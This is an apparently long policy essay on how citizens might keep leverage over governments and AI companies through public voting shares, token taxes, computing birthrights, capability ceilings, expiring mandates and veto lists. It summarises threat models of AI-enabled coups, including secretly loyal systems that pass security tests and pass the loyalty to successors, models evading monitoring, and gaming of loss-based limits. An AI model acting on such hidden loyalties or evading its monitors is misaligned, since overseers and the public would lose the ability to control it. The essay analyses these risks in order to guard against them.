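Imagine a country of ten million adults where AI companies make $1 trillion a year in profit. In one version, the government taxes the companies and pays every adult $30,000 a year, or $300 billion in total, and parliament votes on the payment each year. In the other, every adult holds one voting share in the companies and can't sell, pledge or give it away. Together these shares carry 30% of the profits and half of the votes. Each adult again receives $30,000 a year, and the companies have to raise or cut this dividend in step with the private owners' dividends.

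The private owners then decide to cover a fifth of the country's farmland with data centres and want to halve what the public receives to help pay for it. Under the cash payment, the owners take this plan to a government that gets most of its revenue from them. If parliament agrees, every adult loses $15,000. People can vote the government out at the next election, but the data centres may already be built by then. Before the election, nothing people do can harm the government or the owners very much.

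With the shares, the owners can't halve the public's dividend without halving their own. They also need a shareholders' vote to build. Let *v* be the public's share of the votes and *p* the fraction of those votes that people actually cast, all of them against the plan. If every private owner votes for it, then

votes in favour = (1 − *v*) ÷ ((1 − *v*) + *v* × *p*)

| Public's share of the votes | In favour if the public casts 30% of its votes | In favour if it casts 60% |
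|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 77% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 59% | 42% |

In the United States, individual investors vote only about 30% of the shares they own. At that rate, the plan would pass even if the public held 70% of the votes. Requiring a two-thirds majority for such plans would help a good deal. So would counting every vote the public didn't cast as a vote against, which would let the public always block the plan if it held half the votes.

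The owners could still try to get around the shares. They might double the number of votes and keep the new ones, which would cut the public's half to a quarter, or sell the AI's services for almost nothing to a company that only they owned. Parliament could also abolish the shares, but unlike cancelling a payment, that would mean openly taking people's property, and people could go to court to stop it.

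Congress created shares like these in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by creating corporations and giving about 80,000 people voting shares that they couldn't sell for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders end it. The big regional corporations have kept it.

An earlier attempt went badly. From 1887 the US government divided many Native American reservations into family plots and banned their sale for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials lift the ban early for owners they considered competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land. A ban on selling doesn't protect people from whoever can lift it. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, though much of the loss was land that the government had declared surplus.

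### Ten cents on the dollar

Governments could also tax the use of AI. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on each bill, collected by the country where the customer lives. Greece or Argentina would therefore earn revenue when its residents used American AI, even if the data centre were in a low-tax country.

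AI companies would have a reason to report too few tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computers to check the count. If those firms couldn't, the tax office would charge for the number of tokens that kind of model normally uses. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably check the count or estimate normal use. A company might pass off one model as another or hide the tokens a model uses to reason, and a business that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the count altogether.

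They prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computation because a company that needed only half the computation to produce 1,000 tokens would pay half as much computation tax while replacing just as much human work. A token tax would avoid this problem if it were a fixed amount per token. But they define it as a percentage of the bill, so revenue would also fall whenever tokens got cheaper.

A token tax would do little to keep people in work. If AI does a clerk's $50,000 job for $5,000, a 10% tax raises the price only to $5,500. Irwin and colleagues would also limit the tax to final consumption, so an AI service sold to another business would mostly be exempt.

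The tax would give people one new thing to withhold, their spending on AI services. But suppose the government pays everyone $30,000 a year and each person spends $6,000 of it on those services. A 10% tax would return $600 per person to the government. If half the country boycotted AI for a year, the government would lose an average of $300 per person, or 1% of what it had paid out.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the danger, comparing a government that lives on taxing AI to oil states. They conclude that countries should pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after people. Passing it early would secure the money a government needs to protect people, but it wouldn't make the government depend on its citizens. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so smaller countries would probably have to act together.

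### A share of the machines

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) proposes giving people computing power instead of money. He argues that everyone is born with a brain of roughly similar power, and that this helps keep society balanced. When machines make brains obsolete, he says, each person should get a "computational birthright", a guaranteed amount of computing that nobody can sell, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery. His comparison suggests that people could still lend their computing temporarily, as they lend their brains to employers.

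People who owned computing power would have something to withhold. In Restrepo's model economy, once there are a billion units of computing power, a strike by half the workers cuts output by only 0.5%. If the workers also owned 30% of the computing power and lent it to companies, half of them could withdraw 150 million units and cut output by about 15%.

This holds only if people own a fixed share of the total. If each person had 30 units, and together these made up 30% of a total of one billion, the same holdings would make up 3% after a decade in which the total grew tenfold.

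Another important difference from a brain is that the computing power would sit in a data centre that somebody else ran and could switch off. Money in a bank carries a similar risk. In March 2013 Cyprus closed its banks for 12 days, and customers of the largest one lost nearly half of their deposits above €100,000. Machines in millions of homes would be much harder to seize, but they would waste energy and do less work.

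### A representative for each person

The voting shares were weak mainly because people didn't use them. An AI representative that knew what its owner wanted could read every proposal, explain the few that mattered to her and cast her vote. It could also arrange for five million people to withdraw their computing power on the same morning, which they would find very hard to organise themselves. Such a representative would make other forms of leverage far more effective, but if its owner had no votes, computing power or anything else to withhold, it could only argue on her behalf.

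An AI that represents a citizen would also have to belong to her. Fisher imagines a personal AI that reads original speeches, court rulings and company reports and looks for contradictions. He thinks people will trust it only if its training data and methods are public. He would also keep it weaker than the strongest systems so that nobody could use it to make weapons. That limit is sensible, but a representative much weaker than the government's AI might lose every argument with it or fail to notice a trick. In Fisher's story about 2030, a million citizens combine their computing power to examine a suspicious government system.

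In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and others call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of the person it serves, according to her instructions. They argue that the law should limit this loyalty, since an agent that would do anything for its owner would also bribe officials and threaten witnesses for her.

Someone has to pay for a person's AI representative, and that could make it less loyal to the person. Since 1963, American states have had to provide lawyers for poor people facing serious criminal charges. The same states prosecute those people and set the lawyers' budgets, and many public defenders have far more cases than they can prepare. Millions of AI representatives could also be one system under many names. Big investors with different aims already take much of their advice on shareholder votes from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis.

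### Coups without accomplices

None of these rights would survive if somebody took over the country by force. Doing that has always required many people, and it could fail if enough of them refused. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios ordering them not to obey the generals. Many refused to obey them, and the coup collapsed within days.

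In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need for cooperation, so that a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, and a military robot with this secret loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and gain power until nobody could stop them.

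The second is probably the hardest to detect, because AI helps build later AI. A system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, so a single act of sabotage might eventually affect a whole army.

One proposal is for AI companies to set rules against helping with coups, have outsiders search their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups so that no single group has sole access. Under the same proposal, governments would decide in advance what officials may use AI for, supervise the leading companies closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

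Buying an army's robots from several suppliers makes it less likely that the whole army is disloyal, but more likely that part of it is. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in its robots, independently of the others. An army with one supplier has a 20% chance of being entirely disloyal. With three suppliers, each providing a third of the robots, that chance falls to 0.8% (0.2^3), but the chance that at least a third of the army is disloyal rises to 49% (1 − 0.8^3). Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if the rest of the army would stop a disloyal third. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

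### Officials who say no

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also refuse unlawful orders, as they sometimes do. *Law-Following AI* tells a story set in 2032 in which a president who is losing an election orders the military's hacking agents, through an AI adviser, to kill her opponent. They drive his self-driving bus off a bridge. The article proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require anyone who deploys one in government to show first that it follows the law. Lawsuits afterwards would be a weak deterrent, because officials and states often have immunity.

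Human officials don't always refuse either. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment of at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission found the method unlawful. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it would need new legislation, but it ran for years. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research that attributes the failure to the lack of any step between policy and automated decisions where somebody could test a decision against published criteria. An AI that had read the statute and was free to refuse might have refused to send the first letter.

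But a government that controls parliament can make almost anything lawful. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, in the document it calls Claude's constitution, to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly, by a fair process, and subject to courts and elections, and it may keep supporting such checks when the law no longer requires them.

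Lawfare objects to calling Claude's constitution a "constitution", because a real one limits rulers to protect the ruled. Anthropic can also rewrite the document. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft. That is reasonable in 2026, but it means the document protects people only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

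Fisher would add checks between branches of government. Congress would get its own AI, with as much computing power as the president's, and could inspect everything the president's AI did. Congress could also quickly cut off payment for the executive's computing, because AI works so fast that a month's delay might allow years' worth of abuse. In his story, a president tells the FBI's AI to investigate his political opponents, and it refuses. He then claims that one of them is a terrorist, and it agrees to investigate. Congress's AI notices and alerts a committee of senators.

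This would give leverage to legislators, and to the public only as far as elections kept legislators accountable. Cutting off the money might not be enough. In the 1980s Congress banned military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but officials in the Reagan administration raised money for them by secretly selling missiles to Iran.

### Who enforces any of this?

Votes and shares of computing power are vulnerable in the same way as any other property in an automated country, because AI systems would run the courts and police that protect them. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper, and warns that people could keep voting while losing power.

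This objection applies to everything from Alaska's fund to Fisher's birthright. But pensioners keep their property even though they couldn't fight for it, partly because societies train police officers to uphold their rights. Developers could train AI systems to do the same, perhaps more reliably. Those systems would then refuse an order to ignore the public's votes, and anyone who wanted to take the votes away would have to retrain the systems first.

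Starting early would be important. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people vouch for the first very capable systems while they still build AI themselves and can still blow the whistle. Those systems then audit the next generation, and so on. But if each generation has a 95% chance of preserving the public's rights, the chance that those rights survive 20 generations is only 36% (0.95^20). Fisher would therefore have several independent systems check one another. If they caught nine failures out of ten, the chance would rise to 90% (0.995^20). They would catch far fewer if they had all learned the same mistakes.

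In another story, Fisher describes how this could go wrong. A general complains that the military's AI keeps refusing orders as unethical, and the handful of people with the necessary access remove its ethical limits without anyone else noticing. Whoever can retrain the AI can take away every right it enforces, so permission to retrain it may be the most valuable thing the public could withhold. A country could require a referendum before anyone changed how its AI systems treated votes, shares and elections, and train the systems that run the data centres to reject any version voters had not approved. If the original rules turned out to be a mistake, voters could still correct them.

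Australia's written constitution can be amended only if voters approve. They have rejected 37 of the 45 amendments proposed by governments, and the governments accepted the result each time. But those governments also depended on the voters' work, so this record doesn't show whether governments would accept such results if they no longer needed people to work.

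## Could limits on AI, or stronger humans, keep human decisions decisive?

Governments would still need people's work if AI never got far enough ahead of people to replace them. People could therefore try to narrow the gap by holding AI back or making themselves smarter. They could also look for something besides their work to withhold from governments.

### A ceiling that moves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to set this limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would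 have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the main reason for limiting AI, which is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. Conitzer's example of the ants raises much the same problem. He thought explanation might still work if AI were only modestly beyond us, and a limit on AI capabilities could in principle keep it at that level.

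The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and doesn't mention government. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but offers no way to do so. Its leaders had already written in *governance of superintelligence* in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI, and said they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

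Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a company that had to prove it could monitor each system before building the next would face a real constraint, even if the limit kept rising. But if the company also judged the proof, the strength of the constraint would depend on how cautious the company was.

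### Measuring the gap

OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm, called the loss:

loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = *e*^loss

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

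*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a single measure of prediction error, the model's loss, could track general intelligence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record as a first step. He expects transformative new abilities once the loss falls to about 0.68–0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2 if he uses natural logarithms. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, but he expects current ways of auditing models to become less effective at the same time. Developers would therefore stop at an agreed loss level until they had, for example, a replacement for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

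Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 700. A model that splits the page into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.56 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but both companies would also have to use the same text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

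Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss record too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get feedback. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

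| Models | Loss | Anthropic's overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. If only the first stage of training had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

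A more basic problem is that OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, which perplexity doesn't provide. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans. By this measure AI passed us years ago, when it was still worse than us at almost everything that matters for control. OpenAI's proposed test for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what a model does, is much more relevant.

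Capping AI at the level of the best human experts makes it easier to monitor, but doesn't by itself give ordinary people leverage over whoever monitors it. Such an AI could still do nearly everyone's job. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work soon after AI stops at that level.

### Leaving out one ingredient

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a different proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A chess program is extremely capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous and fairly capable but can only drive. Aguirre would encourage tools like these and "close the gates" to systems that combine all three properties at or above human level.

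He would have governments track the computing power used for AI and cap it at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The more of the three properties a system had, the stricter its safety rules would be. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for any harm, so nobody would have to prove they were careless.

OpenAI's ceiling would allow a system to replace a whole office as long as people could monitor it. Each of Aguirre's tools would lack something that a person had to supply, so many people would keep their work and the leverage it gives them. But developers can often add what a tool lacks with little effort. They turned chatbots into agents largely by letting them use other software and run repeatedly until a task was finished. Companies in 2026 already depend on such agents, so governments would have to take some of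 them away, which is much harder than banning something nobody has yet.

Others propose not building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for going ahead. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, sometimes called Plan S, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

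A lower cap on training computation gives inspectors more time to catch a government that cheats. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train. Suppose also that a government cheating in secret starts at the legal limit and can double its computing every six months. It would need about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, under a cap of 10^26 operations, and about ten doublings, or five years, under a cap of 10^24. Better training methods would shorten both periods.

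Regulators enforcing a ceiling near human ability could have very little time to act. *The Problem* notes that within a year, AI went from losing every match of Go against even the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. A regulator who tested systems every three months would have had about four chances to catch AI in that range. If progress were ten times as fast, AI could pass through the range in five weeks, between one test and the next. Regulators would therefore have to test at fixed steps in training rather than at fixed dates.

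Not building superintelligence would mean giving up whatever it would have done for people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits and partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but under the proposed ban the company wouldn't make that decision.

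### Permission that runs out

If people delegate great powers to AI, they could at least choose a weaker system and a shorter period. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that people who plan to let AI make strategic decisions and build its own successors should use systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy.

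People have long delegated power that expires unless they renew it. The Roman Republic gave a dictator sweeping powers in an emergency, but normally for no more than six months. This worked for centuries, until Sulla, backed by an army, took the office without a time limit in 82 BC. In 1689, England's Parliament gave the Crown power to discipline a standing army, but for less than a year. The king needed the army, so he had to keep asking Parliament to renew that power.

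If an AI system's powers expired every five years, its supporters would have to win a campaign to renew them, instead of its critics having to win one to remove them. If the public were indifferent, the powers would lapse. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, so the system could be removed without its cooperation.

None of this helps if people can't manage without the AI. Suppose a town's staff lose a tenth of their remaining ability to run its services each year they don't practise. After one five-year term they have 59% of it left, after two terms 35%, and after four 12%. Voters could safely refuse to renew the AI's role after the first term, but refusing after the fourth would cut off their own water. Shorter terms wouldn't change this, because the loss depends on how long it has been since people last did the work.

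Regular practice would keep people able to manage without AI. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem pointless, but resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. A town could likewise run its waterworks without AI for two weeks a year. The service would be worse during those weeks, and people would be tempted each year to skip them.

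### Twelve decisions a year

People could also let AI run nearly everything but keep a veto over a short list of irreversible acts. The list might include launching nuclear weapons, releasing organisms or machines that copy themselves, abolishing elections, and changing the goals the governing AI is trained to pursue.

Having people review only a short list of decisions solves much of the problem of volume. The city agency's 40 reviewers had 80,000 working hours a year, or 5.6 seconds for each of 51.2 million decisions. With 12 decisions a year, they would have more than 6,600 hours per decision, enough to commission their own experiments and argue about the results in public. They might still misunderstand some of the advice, but a mistaken veto usually causes only a delay, which is less serious than mistakenly approving something irreversible.

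A veto only lets people stop things, though. If AI chose every option put to a vote, people could prevent the worst outcomes but might never get what they most wanted. The list also needs protection from the reworded proposals that defeated the town council, perhaps through a rule against bringing back a rejected plan in any form for five years.

Some losses come from many small changes rather than a single act. The town's engineers retired one at a time, so no reviewer would have seen a proposal to make the town permanently dependent on AI. To address this, the list could include conditions as well as acts, such as a minimum number of people in each city who can run the water supply. If the number fell below the minimum, automation there would stop until somebody had trained replacements.

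### Cleverer people

OpenAI would let its ceiling rise as people became more capable, so how far it could rise would depend on how much more capable they could become. In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink put an implant in the brain of a paralysed man, Noland Arbaugh, who learned to use it to move a cursor and play chess.

This was an enormous gain for Arbaugh, but a faster connection may do little for people who can already type and talk. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, in tasks from typing to playing video games. If that is right, thinking is the slow part, and an implant could transmit thoughts perfectly without helping people think any faster.

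Genetic selection would change the brain itself. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise intelligence by up to 11.5 IQ points, if scientists understood the genetics well. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points, using the genetic data available then. Either way, a child born in 2028 can't vote until 2046. By comparison, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

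People could instead team up with the machine. After Deep Blue, many hoped that a human with a computer would beat a computer alone, and for a while this was true. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters had computers too. As the programs improved, the human had less and less to add. If a person had an implant that contained a superintelligence, their own brain might likewise have little to add.

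One could test whether such a woman was making her own decisions by looking at what changed them. If she came to care more about quiet streets and her votes changed accordingly, the decisions were hers. But if her votes changed because the manufacturer updated the software, while her wishes stayed the same, she was only passing on the software's decisions. In terms of power, she would still be an ordinary person, because she would neither own nor command the system in her head. She might have less influence than her neighbours without implants.

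Copying a mind into a computer, if it ever becomes possible, could raise human ability much further, because a copied mind might think 100 times faster. It would also undermine voting. If anyone who could pay for the computers could make a million copies of themselves, either each copy would get a vote and the rich would win every election, or the law would have to make a million people share one vote.

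Human enhancement would increase ordinary people's influence most if everyone got it at about the same time and nobody else could alter it or switch it off. It would have to arrive before AI became too capable for enhanced people to catch up, so in practice it depends on limiting AI. Ten years of slower AI progress might help people more than any implant we can currently foresee.

### Nine times larger in ten years

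Any of these arrangements could make a country slower than a rival that does without them. Suppose that one country lets AI run its economy without asking anyone and grows by 150% a year, while another requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 100%. Both have started at the same size. After *t* years the gap is

gap = ((1 + fast growth) ÷ (1 + slow growth))^*t*

so each year the faster country gains a factor of 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25, and after ten years it is 1.25^10, or about 9.3 times as large.

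| Growth with human approval | Rival's size after 10 years | Years until the rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 140% | 1.5 times | 17 |
| 125% | 2.9 times | 6.6 |
| 100% | 9.3 times | 3.1 |
| 50% | 165 times | 1.4 |

The cautious country's economy, in the third row, still doubles every year and ends the decade about 1,000 times larger than it began. The country has given up a third of its growth rate, which would matter far less at today's speeds. If two countries started at the same size and one grew by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the faster one would be 10% larger after ten years and twice as large after 71.

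How long could the people doing the approving take? Suppose AI improves the economy in cycles of 60 days, and human approval adds *d* days to each cycle. The cautious country then multiplies its output each year by

2.5^(60 ÷ (60 + *d*))

Adding 19 days to each cycle cuts growth from 150% to 100%. If the country starts out twice as large as its rival, the longest delay it can accept depends on how long it needs to stay ahead.

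| How long the lead has to last | Delay it can afford in each 60-day cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 186 days |
| 3 years | 20 days |
| 10 years | 5 days |

A country with no lead falls behind if it accepts any delay. But five days is only an average, so people could approve 19 cycles in a row without delay and spend 100 days on the twentieth. A veto that held up a single project would also set a country back much less than one that held up the whole economy. A short list of vetoes could therefore survive a rivalry that would end a general right of approval.

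The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Being nine times larger doesn't let a country dictate to its rival. Russia's nuclear weapons still deter an American attack, even though the American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. Superintelligence might find a way round those weapons, however. Human approval could also speed up growth by preventing expensive mistakes. If both countries accept the same delay, neither falls behind, so a treaty like Plan A's could allow far more human involvement than either country would risk alone.

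Current proposals are modest by comparison. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones, and Anthropic will try one of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates what this would do for the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
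|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to put off its next pretraining run by six weeks will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They suggest that rivals could tolerate the proposed waits fairly easily but would gain little from them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, and resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

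### "The Plan is No Plan"

As far as Mowshowitz can tell, every alternative to letting AI take charge is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

Mowshowitz's example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks this is an excellent account of what would have to happen, but the proposal requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

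The growth figures support Mowshowitz as long as countries act alone. A country that keeps its human approvals loses more economically each year, and a government that drops them gains at once. Companies face the same pressure from one another, and a company can't deter its competitors with nuclear weapons. But the fact that Mowshowitz hasn't seen a stable arrangement doesn't show that none is possible.

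The objection also applies to his exception, a ban on superintelligence. A ban needs inspectors, penalties and an agreement between rivals, just as a ceiling does, and a country that breaks it gains even more. A ban does have advantages, because its low limit gives inspectors more warning and nobody has to keep judging whether a new system is safe enough. If governments could enforce a ban, they could probably enforce a fairly low ceiling with a short list of vetoes. If they can't enforce either, a handover may happen whether or not anyone chose it.

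### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had limited how capable AI may become, but legislators had begun to propose such limits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest in slowing AI development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but it wouldn't stop them from using a more capable one internally.

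California may move sooner. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill could lead to absolute limits on capability, with the government deciding when to move them. Elected officials would then have the power that OpenAI's proposal left unassigned, and Californians could vote some of them out. Another bill introduced at the same time would impose a moratorium.

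International efforts to limit AI consisted mostly of statements. Faisal reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which amounts to a human veto over one kind of decision. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

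Amodei also wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. A hotline alone would let each government tell the other about an accident, but it wouldn't require either to stop building more capable systems.
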